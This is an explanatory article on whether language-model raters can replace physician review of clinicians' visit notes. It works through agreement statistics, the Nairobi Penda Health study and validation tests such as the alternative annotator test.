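# Language-model ratings of clinicians' visit notes as a substitute for physician quality review

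## How physicians review visit notes, and how often they agree

In physician quality review, a physician who did not treat the patient reads the record of a visit and judges the care documented in it. The main document is the visit note, where the treating clinician writes down the patient's history, examination, tests, diagnosis and treatment plan. Review is slow and expensive, and two physicians who read the same note often disagree.

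Language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, can now read every note. A model rater, or LLM judge, is a language model that receives a note and a scoring form and returns ratings in place of a reviewer. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), physicians and models rated visits to clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. On most measures, two models agreed with physicians more often than physicians agreed with each other. The value of that result depends on how well physicians agree.

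### What a reviewer does with a note

Most reviewers work from a form. *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* (Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues, 2016) describes one on which physicians went through the separate parts of a patient's record before giving an overall verdict. *Two-epoch cross-sectional case record review protocol comparing quality of care*, a study plan for comparing weekend and weekday emergency admissions, has reviewers write a short judgment and score overall care from 1 to 5. They also date each error, assign it to a domain such as diagnosis or monitoring, and decide whether it harmed the patient. In Nairobi, independent physicians read notes without patient identifiers and looked for errors in history-taking, investigations, diagnosis and treatment. A score of 1 or 2 on a five-point scale counted as an error, a threshold meant to identify clinically meaningful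 errors.

The simplest use of the verdict is feedback to the clinic or clinician, and a more serious use is the appraisal of individuals. A literature review from the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care argues that often only a peer, who does similar work, can judge a professional's practice. *Beyond Compliance*, a paper on the theory of peer review, lists hospital accreditation, clinical audit and the periodic revalidation of doctors as further uses, and describes as mixed the evidence that any of this improves care.

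Researchers use the ratings as an outcome, as Korom and colleagues did when they compared clinicians who had decision support from a language model during visits with clinicians who had none. Review can also serve as a safety check on an AI tool. Before that study, the quality team at Penda Health, the clinic network involved, scored an earlier version of the tool on 100 randomly selected cases, from 1 for actively harmful advice to 5 for outstanding. The team gave 64 fives, 21 fours and 14 threes, and one case had too little documentation to score.

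Such reviews typically cover about a hundred cases because physicians need a long time to read and rate each one. In *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025), physicians at the University of Wisconsin took a median of about ten minutes to read a patient's notes and rate a summary of them. Penda records more than 1,000 visits a day. At ten minutes a note, reading each day's notes once would take about 167 hours, or the full working day of some twenty physicians. Notes from a single clinic visit are probably shorter than the Wisconsin bundles, which ran to about 3,000 words. But even at five minutes a note, Penda would need about ten full-time readers, and it has only a little over 100 clinicians.

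So organisations review only a sample of records. The plan in NHS England's *Preventable Incidents, Survival and Mortality* (2021) was to review 100 randomly selected deaths in each of 24 hospital trusts. The plan for the weekend study was to have 80 reviewers read 4,000 records, only 800 of which would get a second reading. Second readings are the first thing organisations cut when money is short, and without them nobody can tell how much a score depends on the reviewer.

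### Judgment or checklist, note or care

In implicit review, also called holistic review, the physician reads the record and decides from experience whether the care was good. In explicit review, the reader checks the record against written criteria, usually drawn from clinical guidelines, such as whether the clinician measured oxygen saturation or the patient got the recommended drug. Structured implicit review lies between the two. The physician uses a form that specifies which aspects of care to rate and on what scale, but judges each aspect by their own standards.

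Explicit criteria are easier to apply consistently, and a non-physician can often apply them, but they miss anything that isn't on the list. Penda ran into this limit in its own clinics before it used language models. In 2019 and 2020 it built decision trees for some common conditions into its electronic record, and within a year adherence to guidelines rose from a national baseline of 40% to over 90%. Large gaps remained in history-taking, diagnostic accuracy and patient management, where clinicians face far more situations than anyone had written rules for.

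Reviewers may rate the documentation, meaning whether the note is clear, complete, organised and accurate, or the quality of care, meaning what the clinician did for the patient. These ratings can differ, because a well-organised note can record an antibiotic that the patient did not need, and a careful examination can be recorded in three words. The best-known form for rating documentation is the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument. Physicians using its nine-item version, the PDQI-9, score attributes such as whether a note is up to date and consistent, each from 1 to 5. Stetson, Bakken and colleagues (2012), in *Assessing Electronic Note Quality Using the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9)*, tested it on admission notes, progress notes and discharge summaries, comparing 24 attending physicians and chief residents with a reference group of seven directors of training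 programmes.

In practice, the quality of care is hard to separate from the quality of the note. A reviewer who finds no mention of fever in the history cannot tell whether the clinician failed to ask about it or failed to write down the answer. Penda encountered this problem while tuning its adviser. Early versions raised alarms about missing parts of the history so often that clinicians would have had to drastically change how they documented visits.

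### Three measures of agreement

Within-one agreement is the share of cases in which two raters' scores differ by no more than one point. It is simple to understand, but high agreement is easy to reach. Two raters who pick whole numbers from 1 to 5 at random will be within one point of each other 52% of the time, and two who use only 4 and 5 will always agree by this measure. The measure also counts a 2 and a 3 as agreement, although under the Nairobi definition a 2 is a rated error and a 3 is not.

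Kappa corrects for chance. Suppose two physicians read the same 100 notes and mark each as containing an error or not.

| | B: error | B: no error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: error** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **A: no error** | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| **Total** | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 80 notes, so observed agreement is 0.80. But each of them marks an error in 20% of notes. If they did so independently, they would both mark an error in 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 of notes and both mark none in 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which makes 0.68 by luck alone. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could have been:

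kappa = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

Zero means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The modest result is consistent with the table, where B confirmed only half of the errors that A found.

Kappa also depends on how common errors are. If the physicians still agree on 80 of 100 notes, but agree that 40 contain errors and 40 are clean, kappa rises to 0.60. If they agree on 2 notes with errors and 78 clean notes, it falls to 0.05. For scales with more than two steps, weighted kappa gives partial credit for ratings that are close but not identical, as Cassidy (2002) explains in an account of chart audits at a health insurer.

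The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variation in scores that comes from differences between records, rather than from some reviewers being harsher than others or from noise. In *Profiling Quality of Care* (Hofer, Asch and colleagues, 2004), 12 reviewers carried out 496 structured implicit reviews of 70 patients' records from US veterans' clinics, each covering a year of treatment. For hypertension, the variance was 0.75 between patients, 0.15 between reviewers and 0.72 from noise, so the correlation was 0.75 / 1.62, or 0.46. For a mixed group of acute conditions, the total variance was also 1.62, but the variance between patients was only 0.26, so the correlation was 0.16.

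One more formula matters for everything that follows. Averaging several reviewers cancels some of the noise, so an average is more reliable than a single opinion. If one reviewer has reliability *r*, the average of *k* reviewers has reliability

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Under the Spearman–Brown formula, if one reviewer's ratings have a reliability (*r*) of 0.25, the average of 12 reviewers' ratings has a reliability of 0.80. A published intraclass correlation may describe one reviewer or the average of a panel, and abstracts often omit this detail.

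All three measures assess reliability, which is whether repeated ratings agree. They do not directly assess validity, which is whether the ratings measure the quality of care. For example, reviewers who share a mistaken belief about a drug can agree on a rating that is wrong.

### How reliable physician review has proved

*An instrument for quality assurance in work capacity evaluation* (Strahl, Gerlich and colleagues, 2019) reports that Goldman's 1992 analysis of peer assessment studies found an average weighted kappa of 0.31, and that a later systematic review by Lilford and colleagues found values from 0.32 to 0.70. Reliability in the later review tended to be higher when reviewers had explicit criteria. *Comparison of case note review methods for evaluating quality and safety* (Hutchinson, Coster and colleagues, 2010) found the same pattern when staff in nine English hospitals reviewed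 the same records of heart failure and chronic lung disease using both free judgment and a checklist. Pairs of reviewers from the same profession reached intraclass correlations of 0.46 to 0.52 with free judgment and 0.61 to 0.88 with the checklist.

Physicians have agreed less when judging whether harm was preventable. In 2001 Hayward and Hofer reported on 111 deaths at seven US veterans' hospitals. According to California Healthline's *JAMA Study Refutes IOM Report Estimates of Medical Errors*, the reviewing physicians thought optimal care could have prevented 22.7% of the deaths, and called 6% probably or definitely preventable. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues later analyzed those 111 records, along with records of 191 deaths from British hospitals, and estimated the reliability of a single review at 0.23 in the American data and 0.27 in the British. This means about three quarters of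 the variation in single-review scores came from something other than differences between the deaths.

When true cases are rare, this unreliability inflates the count, because stray high scores outnumber stray low ones. After Manaseki-Holland and colleagues removed the noise statistically, the share of deaths that a typical reviewer would call probably or definitely preventable fell below 1%. They also calculated that judging a single death with a reliability of 0.8 would take 12 independent reviews. A hospital-wide average needs far fewer reviews per case, since errors in individual scores partly cancel. A review process can therefore be reliable enough to compare two groups of clinics even if it is much too unreliable to appraise one doctor on one case.

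In *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating* (Forster, Taljaard and colleagues, 2012), thirty trained physicians each read the same 319 reports of patients who had done badly after leaving hospital and judged whether medical care was the cause. The median kappa between pairs of physicians was 0.26. One physician blamed medical care in 7% of cases and another in 68%. All thirty agreed on only seven cases, all of which they judged not to be caused by medical care. Country, years since graduation and earlier experience of peer review did not explain why some physicians blamed care more often than others. Estimates of each physician's sensitivity, the share of true adverse events that the physician flags, ranged from 0.06 to 0.93. These estimates deserve some caution because the researchers used the same thirty physicians' opinions to infer statistically which cases were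 true adverse events.

*Peer review of the quality of care* (1997), a study of 313 frail older patients, identified three causes of poor agreement between reviewers. Reviewers could not tell well-managed cases from badly managed ones, some were harsher or more lenient than others, and physicians' ratings differed systematically from nurse practitioners'. No rating of the process of care had a reliability above 0.40, though five ratings of outcomes did. *Health Care Quality*, a US government research summary, describes another study in which nurses and physicians reading the same records agreed about quality little better than chance.

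The first of those causes also explains the contrast that Hofer and colleagues found between hypertension and acute illness. Physicians could see larger differences between good and poor care for hypertension because the evidence on how to treat it is firmer, not because they reviewed it more carefully. Hofer and colleagues advised more caution when using this kind of review for short, acute illnesses, which account for a good part of the visits to walk-in clinics in Nairobi and elsewhere.

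### Why one validation reported 0.867

Against this background the Wisconsin result looks like a different world. The team there adapted the PDQI-9 to summaries that language models write from patients' records. The new form, the PDSQI-9, also has nine attributes. It drops two of the old ones and adds citations to the source notes and the absence of stigmatising language. Seven trained physicians rated 779 summaries, and the intraclass correlation was 0.867. (The 779 must count completed ratings, since the set held only 200 distinct summaries.)

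Much of the gap between 0.23 and 0.867 is statistical, because 0.867 is the reliability of the average rating from a five-physician panel. The Spearman–Brown formula puts the reliability of a single physician's rating at about 0.57. The table compares the studies on the same basis.

| What physicians rated | One reviewer | Average of five |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written summaries, PDSQI-9 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
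| A year of hypertension care (Hofer and colleagues) | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| Care for acute conditions (Hofer and colleagues) | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| Preventability of death, UK (Manaseki-Holland and colleagues) | 0.27 | 0.65 |
| Preventability of death, US (Manaseki-Holland and colleagues) | 0.23 | 0.60 |

Even this comparison slightly favors the PDSQI-9. Its version of the statistic measures consistency, so it doesn't count a reviewer's harshness as error if the reviewer is consistently harsh, while the versions in the other rows do. The single-reviewer figure for hypertension would be 0.51 if it were also measured for consistency.

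The task explains much of the remaining difference in agreement. The Wisconsin team needed summaries of very uneven quality to test the form, so it prompted the models to omit and invent information, and gave two weaker models only bad instructions. Wide differences between summaries raise an intraclass correlation, as they did for hypertension. Agreement is also easier on attributes that are nearly matters of fact, such as whether a summary cites its sources, which had a panel correlation of 0.947. The correlation was 0.500 for comprehensibility, on which almost every summary scored well. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* also reports Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement for several raters. It was 0.575 overall, but 0.394 for accuracy and 0.348 for usefulness, both close to what Goldman found in 1992.

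Agreement is even higher when reviewers only extract facts and don't judge the quality of care. Two readers who extracted predefined items from charts for *Medical Marijuana Documentation Practices in Patient Electronic Health Records* reached a kappa of 0.97.

Training probably helped in Wisconsin, though it is hard to say how much. Before they started, raters studied three worked examples, attended a live session, practised, and had to show agreement on three further cases. Yet in the study by Strahl and colleagues, 19 physicians rated medical reports for disability pensions after two days of training and with a detailed manual, and their agreement on the overall verdict was still only fair (0.39 on Kendall's W, another index that runs from 0 to 1). The aim of training also matters. For the reviews of American deaths, the trainers tried to prevent disagreements caused by misreading a form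 or overlooking a page, but not differences of opinion.

Two further studies report widely different agreement figures for the same documents. *QNOTE*, which tested a form for scoring outpatient notes, reports agreement of 0.82 when physicians scored 12 elements of a note and added them up, and 0.24 when they gave the whole note one score. The same 16 physicians rated the same 300 notes, from patients with type 2 diabetes, both ways. The detailed form explains some of the difference, because adding up items cancels noise much as adding reviewers does. But the first figure is an intraclass correlation and the second a kappa, so the statistic changed along with the scoring method.

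The same ratings can produce very different agreement figures. In Deschepper's *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (2026), 31 clinicians in Flanders answered yes-or-no questions about 30 AI-written summaries. Their answers gave a median kappa of 0.36 and an intraclass correlation of 0.945. Deschepper attributes the gap largely to lopsided answers, since nearly everyone said yes to the questions about layout, which lowers kappa. Averaging across clinicians seems to be the bigger reason. *Beyond kappa* (Banerjee, 1999) explains that a single-rater intraclass correlation for yes-or-no ratings is a form of kappa, so the two figures should be close. If 0.945 is the reliability of all 31 clinicians' ratings averaged together, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.36 for one clinician, the same as the median kappa.

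### How a model rater works

A general-purpose language model can rate visit notes without special training on medical notes, because the prompt (the text it receives) supplies everything specific to the task. The prompt contains the visit note, instructions, the scoring form, and usually a few example notes with the scores they should get. The model returns a score for each item on the form and a short reason for each score. Software stores the scores, and a physician who doubts one can check the reason against the note.

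Korom and colleagues describe Penda's decision-support model, which has nearly the same layout. The prompt opens with facts about the clinics and a summary of the relevant guidelines, followed by the task, a definition of each category, and sample responses for each level of severity. The model returns a colour (green, yellow or red), a reason for the colour, and an action for the clinician to consider. It could be used to rate notes if it ran after the visit instead of during it, gave scores from 1 to 5 instead of colours, and left out the action.

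A model rater's instructions and examples serve the same purpose as training sessions for physicians, and small changes in them can change its ratings. Penda's team made missing vital signs trigger a red alert every time by including such cases among the prompt's examples. When incomplete histories triggered too many red alerts, the team edited the prompt to set a more lenient threshold. In a model rater, the same edit would raise or lower the rated error rate at every clinic at once. With thirty physicians, differences in harshness partly offset each other, but the writer of a single prompt sets one level of harshness for all the ratings, knowingly or not.

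Ratings also depend on the model and its settings. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same note can get a 3 on one run and a 2 on the next. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness, and Deschepper had GPT-4o write its summaries with the temperature at zero to reduce this variation. Penda built its adviser so that a better or cheaper model could replace GPT-4o without other changes. A health system that did this with a model rater would be replacing its entire review panel at once, and a jump in the error rate afterward could come from the clinics or from the new model.

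## Why a model can agree with physicians more than they agree with each other

A model can agree with physicians more than they agree with each other without being a better judge of care, because its ratings may simply be more consistent. When two physicians rate the same note, each adds some noise. One might skim the history, while the other might dislike a particular antibiotic. The difference between their scores reflects noise from both physicians, whereas the difference between a physician's score and a noiseless rater's reflects only the physician's noise.

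### Shared judgment plus noise

Suppose each physician's score is a shared judgment plus noise. The shared judgment is the average score that a very large panel of such physicians would give the note, and the noise is independent between physicians. If the shared judgment accounts for a fraction *r* of the variance in scores, two physicians' scores correlate at *r*, because the shared judgment is all they have in common.

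Now take a noiseless rater, who always gives the shared judgment itself. If physicians' scores have a variance of 1, the noiseless rater's scores have a variance of *r*, and the covariance between the two is also *r*. So

correlation with one physician = *r* / (√*r* × 1) = √*r*

If two physicians' ratings correlate at *r* = 0.25, close to what Manaseki-Holland and colleagues found for preventable deaths, the noiseless rater's ratings correlate with each physician's at 0.5.

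That 0.5 is also an upper limit, because no rater can predict the noise specific to one physician's ratings. A correlation that looks mediocre may therefore be the best possible. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about scoring models against a majority vote. Individual people also disagree with the majority, so a model's score means little without knowing how well a person would score.

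A model can agree with physicians more than they agree with each other while staying well below the ceiling. If its scores correlate at *c* with the physicians' shared judgment, they correlate at *c*√*r* with one physician's scores, which is more than *r* whenever *c* is more than √*r*. This threshold is lower when physicians agree less. When *r* is 0.25, a model with a *c* of 0.6 shares only 36% of its variance with the physicians' shared judgment, but it correlates with individual physicians at 0.30, while they correlate with each other at 0.25.

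An average of several physicians' scores has the same advantage. Under the same assumptions, the mean score of three physicians correlates with a fourth physician's at 0.35, and the mean of 12 correlates with a thirteenth's at 0.45. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, prove that, by their measure, the best possible model rater gives the majority verdict when ratings are categories and the mean when they are numbers. Language models learn from text by many writers, so their ratings may resemble an average opinion, but this explanation is a conjecture.

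### The yes-or-no version, applied to Nairobi

The same reasoning works for marking errors. Suppose a very large panel would find an error in half of the visits. Each physician matches the panel's verdict with probability *a* and the model matches it with probability *m*, whichever way the verdict goes, and their mistakes are independent. Two physicians agree when both match the panel or both miss, which happens with probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)². Everyone marks errors in half of the visits, so chance agreement is 0.5, and

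physician–physician kappa = (*a*² + (1 − *a*)² − 0.5) / 0.5 = (2*a* − 1)²

model–physician kappa = (2*a* − 1)(2*m* − 1)

For treatment errors in Nairobi, Korom and colleagues report a kappa of 0.223 between physicians and 0.346 between physicians and GPT-4.1, one of the two OpenAI models they tested as raters. The square root of 0.223 is 0.472, so *a* is about 0.74. Dividing 0.346 by 0.472 gives 0.733, so *m* is about 0.87. A majority vote of three such physicians would match the large panel in 83% of visits, and a vote of five in 88%. On these assumptions, GPT-4.1 would match the panel about as often as a vote among three to five physicians.

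The assumption that half of visits contain an error is roughly right for treatment but too high for history-taking. The effect sizes that Korom and colleagues report imply that physicians marked a treatment error in about 57% of visits without decision support and 49% of visits with it. For history-taking, the figures are about 28% and 19%.

Kappa depends on how common errors are, which can badly distort these estimates. If *a* stays at 0.74 and *m* at 0.87 but the panel finds errors in only 10% of visits, kappa falls to 0.10 between physicians and 0.15 between physicians and the model. The formulas above would then give 0.66 for *a* and 0.75 for *m*, both too low. Deschepper therefore reports kappa with a prevalence index, which runs from 0 when yes and no answers are balanced to 1 when they are highly skewed.

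A different assumption about mistakes removes the problem. Omar and colleagues simulate raters who give the true label some of the time and otherwise guess, using each label as often as it occurs in the data. Kappa between two such raters is the product of the shares of items on which they do not guess, however rare errors are. Under this assumption, a Nairobi physician followed the panel in 47% of visits and guessed in the rest, while GPT-4.1 followed it in 73%. Real physicians probably fit neither assumption exactly, because some are harsher than others and some notes are harder to rate, so 0.74 and 0.87 are only rough illustrations.

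### Scores near the middle

A rater can also raise within-one agreement by avoiding extreme scores. Suppose physicians' scores are spread evenly from 1 to 5. A rater who always answers 3 is within one point of every 2, 3 and 4, or 60% of the scores, compared with 52% agreement between two raters who choose scores from 1 to 5 at random. Choosing randomly among 2, 3 and 4 also gives 60%, because each of those scores has a neighbour on both sides, while 1 and 5 have only one. A rater could gain these eight points without reading the notes, and the gain is about the size of GPT-4.1's lead over pairs of physicians on treatment (75.6% against 67.1%).

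This habit shows up as a low kappa. A rater who always answers 3 never marks an error, so they agree with physicians only as often as chance would predict, and an ordinary kappa is zero. Korom and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa, which estimates chance agreement from both raters' pooled scores and gives such a rater an even lower value. If physicians mark errors in 40% of notes and the rater marks none, Fleiss' kappa is −0.25.

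GPT-4.1 also had a clear lead on kappa for treatment, so middle scores cannot explain that result. They could explain more of the result for history-taking, where GPT-4.1 led pairs of physicians by nine points on within-one agreement but had only a slightly higher kappa (0.283 against 0.260).

Even a good rater can give cautious scores. When *r* is 0.25, a noiseless rater's scores spread only half as widely as a physician's, because averaging removes the extremes. The narrower spread matters if a health system counts every 1 or 2 as an error. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 3.2, and physicians' scores have a standard deviation of 1.2. After rounding, physicians would give a 1 or 2 to about 28% of notes, while the noiseless rater would do so for only about 12%, despite being the better rater.

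### Length, completeness and shared mistakes

The same algebra applies whatever physicians' scores have in common. Suppose 10% of the variance in their scores comes from the quality of care, 15% from the length of the note and 75% from noise, and that length and quality are unrelated. Two physicians' scores still correlate at 0.25. The scores of a model that only counts words correlate with each physician's at √0.15, or 0.39. The model therefore agrees with physicians more than they agree with each other, even though its scores are unrelated to the quality of care and each physician's scores correlate with it at √0.10, or 0.32.

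Nobody has shown that model raters of visit notes are this shallow, but language-model judges have some biases that could make them so. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used a language model to judge other systems' output. It lists a preference for longer answers and too much credit for fluent but weak reasoning among the known biases of such judges. Physicians may not share these biases.

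In Nairobi, though, the scoring form gave physicians and models the same reason to prefer fuller notes. The history score depended on how much the clinician had documented. A treatment plan with all the right drugs got a 4 instead of a 5 if the note contained no advice to the patient and no follow-up plan, and physicians found advice or follow-up missing in more than half of visits. By the end of the study, clinicians with decision support wrote notes with a median length of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for those without it.

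Physicians and models can also make the same mistakes. The form gave the lowest treatment score to any antibiotic without an indication in the documented findings. If the clinician had a good reason but did not write it down, a physician and a model would both wrongly mark an error. A physician and a model rater unfamiliar with Kenyan practice could also both mistake a normal local treatment for an error. Of the 108 physicians who rated the visits, 29 were from Kenya, and some Penda clinicians complained that the decision-support model did not follow Kenyan guidelines closely enough.

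Shared mistakes lower every rater's estimated accuracy. Suppose the large panel is right about treatment in only 80% of visits, and its mistakes are unrelated to individual raters' disagreements with it. A physician who matches the panel 74% of the time is then right in 64% of visits, and a model that matches it 87% of the time is right in 72%. If the panel is right in only half of visits, so are the physician and the model, but the two kappas do not change.

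### Comparing the model with a panel

Comparing the model with the average of several physicians' ratings helps separate these explanations, because averaging removes noise and leaves whatever the physicians share. The table shows correlations for the earlier example, in which 10% of the variance comes from quality, 15% from length and 75% from noise.

| Rater | With one physician | With the average of 12 physicians | With the average of 12, on notes of equal length |
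|---|---|---|---|
| Noiseless rater | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Another physician | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Word counter | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always answers 3 | none | none | none |

The panel exposes the rater who always answers 3, but not the one who scores notes by counting words, because the word counter's correlation rises along with the noiseless rater's. Comparing only notes of equal length exposes the word counter. Matching notes in this way works for any feature someone has thought to measure, but it cannot find a mistaken belief that physicians and the model share.

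A fair comparison also has to test each physician against a panel that excludes them, because otherwise physicians get credit for agreeing with themselves. With the Nairobi estimates, a physician would match the majority of a three-person panel 81% of the time if their own vote counted towards it. GPT-4.1, with no vote, would match it 74% of the time, so it would look worse than the physicians even though it was closer to the large panel's view.

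Calderon and colleagues built their alternative annotator test on this idea. The test needs at least three people to rate 50 to 100 items. Suppose physicians A and B mark an error in a note, physician C does not, and the model does. When the analyst sets C aside, the model matches both A and B, and C matches neither, so the model does better. When the analyst sets A aside instead, the model and A each match B but not C, and the tie counts for both.

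For each physician, the analyst calculates the share of notes on which the model did at least as well as the physician and the share on which the physician did at least as well as the model. The model beats the physician if its share is significantly higher than the physician's share minus a margin. After correcting for multiple comparisons, the analyst passes the model if it beats at least half of the physicians.

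The margin reflects the higher cost of human ratings. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowd workers and 0.2 for experts. For visit notes, 0.2 is far too generous. With three physicians, yes-or-no ratings and the assumptions above, the gap between the two shares is half the gap between the two kappas. GPT-4.1 would lead by about 0.06 on treatment. A coin toss, whose kappa with physicians is zero, would trail by only 0.11, well inside the margin. Calderon and colleagues expect strong disagreement among raters to make the test harder to pass because it makes the results noisier. That noise would often make the coin toss fail with 100 notes, but it would usually pass with 400.

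A health system that uses this test on visit notes should therefore set the margin at or near zero. It would then need roughly 400 notes, all read by the same three physicians, to detect a lead as small as GPT-4.1's.

Results can also differ between parts of one task. Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one model passed with some form of prompt. But on photographs of skin lesions, models passed on questions about colour and did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders. In Nairobi, too, GPT-4.1 did not beat pairs of physicians on investigations, so a pass on treatment would be weak evidence that it would pass on other items on the form.

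### Testing when different physicians read different notes

The alternative annotator test requires the same people to rate many of the same items, which rarely happens in routine review. The version by Omar and colleagues works with any mix of raters, as long as each item has at least three human ratings. The analyst repeatedly draws three of an item's human ratings, replaces one with the model's, and compares disagreement before and after the swap. The model passes if the swap raises disagreement by no more than 10%, after allowing for sampling error.

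The Nairobi data cannot be used for either test because no visit had more than two physician ratings. Having a third physician rate about 100 of the 1,387 visits that two physicians had rated would nearly meet the requirements of the newer test, although yes-or-no ratings need somewhat more. If the assumptions above hold, swapping in GPT-4.1 would raise agreement on treatment errors from 0.22 to about 0.31. Such a rise would not be unusual, since the model passed and also raised agreement in 49 of the 201 pairings of a model with a dataset that Omar and colleagues tested.

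A coin toss would fail the newer test at Nairobi's level of agreement, but the test is still lenient. Allowing disagreement to rise by 10% would let agreement on treatment fall from 0.22 to 0.15. With enough notes, a model that matched the large panel in only 62% of visits could pass, although physicians match it in 74%. In the basic simulations with 200 items, models noisier than the people passed less than 5% of the time, but in all of those cases the people agreed with each other at about 0.36 or more. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2, and the Nairobi kappas, from 0.22 to 0.29, are only just above that.

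One dataset, photographs of everyday objects with their original labels, allowed a check against known answers. People labelled 94% of the photographs correctly. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed the statistical test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is reassuring about the statistics, but less so about visit notes, because physicians agree far less on them and there is no answer key.

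Omar and colleagues state that their test cannot detect errors that the model shares with people. They simulated a shared bias, in which people and the model tended to pick the same wrong label when they erred, and noisier models still rarely passed. But the simulated people gave the true label at least half the time, so their agreement with the model still came mostly from correct labels. The simulation does not cover the Nairobi case that matters most, in which most physicians would call a sound treatment an error.

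### When more than one score is defensible

All of this assumes that each note has one right score. In one Nairobi visit, a blood test showed that a two-year-old with vomiting had anaemia, but the clinician first recorded only tonsillitis. On the rating form, diagnosis gets a 3 if an "important" additional diagnosis is missing and a 2 if a "critical" one is. Physicians could reasonably choose either score, but only a 2 counts as an error.

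Suppose 30% of notes could reasonably be rated either 2 or 3, and physicians split evenly between the two. Two physicians would then agree on half of those notes. A model that always chose 2 would also agree with each physician on half of them, so its raw agreement would be no worse than a physician's. But its rated error rate would be 15 percentage points higher, because it would count all of those notes as errors and physicians would count only half.

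Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues address this problem in their 2025 paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. One simple approach is to have physicians mark every score they would accept, and to count the model as wrong only when it gives a score that none of them accepts. This separates real mistakes from disagreements about where one score ends and the next begins. Requiring physicians to choose a single score mixes the two.

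Physicians may also disagree because they belong to groups with different standards. Omar and colleagues tested this on ratings of chatbot safety from 13 overlapping demographic groups. Four models passed with all the raters pooled, but only one passed in every group. A model could likewise pass with the whole Nairobi panel and fail with its Kenyan members, whose standards are arguably the ones that matter for Kenyan clinics. Checking this would require at least three Kenyan ratings for each visit.

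The higher kappa for treatment in Nairobi is therefore good evidence that GPT-4.1 predicted what a large panel of these physicians would say better than a single physician did. This would hold even if the panel gave too much weight to length or was wrong about local practice, because a model can predict a biased panel too. For the same reason, the higher kappa does not show that the model recognises good care. Settling that question would require notes with known errors or evidence about the patient from outside the note, not more physicians reading the same notes.

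## Other head-to-head comparisons of model and clinician raters

Few studies besides the Nairobi one have compared model and clinician ratings of notes that clinicians wrote. Researchers mostly use model raters to test AI systems, so the rated text is usually AI-generated. Of the 134 studies that Li and colleagues reviewed, 21 dealt with clinical documentation, and those focused on model-generated notes and summaries.

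Agreement between models and experts looks high in this literature. Simple agreement ranged from 0.66 to 0.96 in 13 studies, with a median of 0.83. Ten studies reported kappas between 0.59 and 0.88, all well above the 0.346 that GPT-4.1 reached on treatment errors in Nairobi.

Such figures can vary greatly with the choice of reference standard. Li and colleagues cite work on AI-written medical summaries (Chen, Wen and Zulkernine, 2025) in which one model agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time and with the majority of experts 51% of the time. When experts split on a yes-or-no rating, either answer matches at least one of them, so the model fails the first test only when the experts all agree and it disagrees with them. Adding experts to the panel makes that test easier to pass.

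### Notes and diagnoses by clinicians

In an early comparison in 2024, Burke and colleagues had ChatGPT 3.5 score notes by 168 first-year medical students, each of whom had interviewed a person trained to play a patient. The scoring form listed 85 elements of the case. ChatGPT scored 1.0% of the items incorrectly, while the people who had played the patient scored 7.2% incorrectly. These people were not clinicians, and the task was the simplest form of explicit review, requiring no judgment about whether the care was good.

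Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, came closer to ordinary physician review. They compared eight models with physicians on five tasks, including scoring consultation notes. Attending physicians, residents and a chatbot had written the notes about cases from NEJM Healer, an online training tool. The ten-point form gives points for reasoning shown in the note: a summary of the case, a list of possible diagnoses, and arguments for the leading diagnosis and the alternatives.

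Two physicians' scores were within one point of each other for 77% of these notes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came within one point of the physicians' score for 82%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for 78% and OpenAI's GPT-5 for 75%. On weighted kappa, however, Claude's agreement with the physicians was 0.81, below the 0.83 between the two physicians. The form also leaves out treatment, the item on which GPT-4.1 did best in Nairobi.

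*Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?* (Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues, 2026) included diagnoses by doctors treating real patients in South African public hospitals. Panels of two specialists reviewed 300 cases and disagreed with the ward's diagnosis in 137. That share is high partly because the team chose more than half of the cases for poor agreement between the ward and AI models. Three models (Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3) then scored the ward diagnoses for safety, and gave lower scores where the panel had disagreed with the ward.

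This was a fairly easy test, because the prompt contained the panel's diagnosis. The models only had to judge how much the ward's diagnosis differed from it and how dangerous the difference was. A health system rating thousands of routine visits has no expert diagnosis to put in the prompt.

### AI-written notes and summaries

Summaries are well suited to model rating because the model can check each statement against the source notes. The Wisconsin team behind the PDSQI-9 tested model raters on summaries in *Evaluating clinical AI summaries with large language models as judges* (Croxford and colleagues, 2025), where OpenAI's o3-mini reached an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with physicians. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of AI second opinions, cites this work as a success on a relatively constrained task.

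Li and colleagues describe a study by Vasilev and colleagues in which model raters were also unreliable when scoring summaries for redundancy, coherence, grammar and invented facts. In some cases the models' scores tracked experts' scores less closely than BERTScore did. BERTScore is an automatic measure of how similar two texts are.

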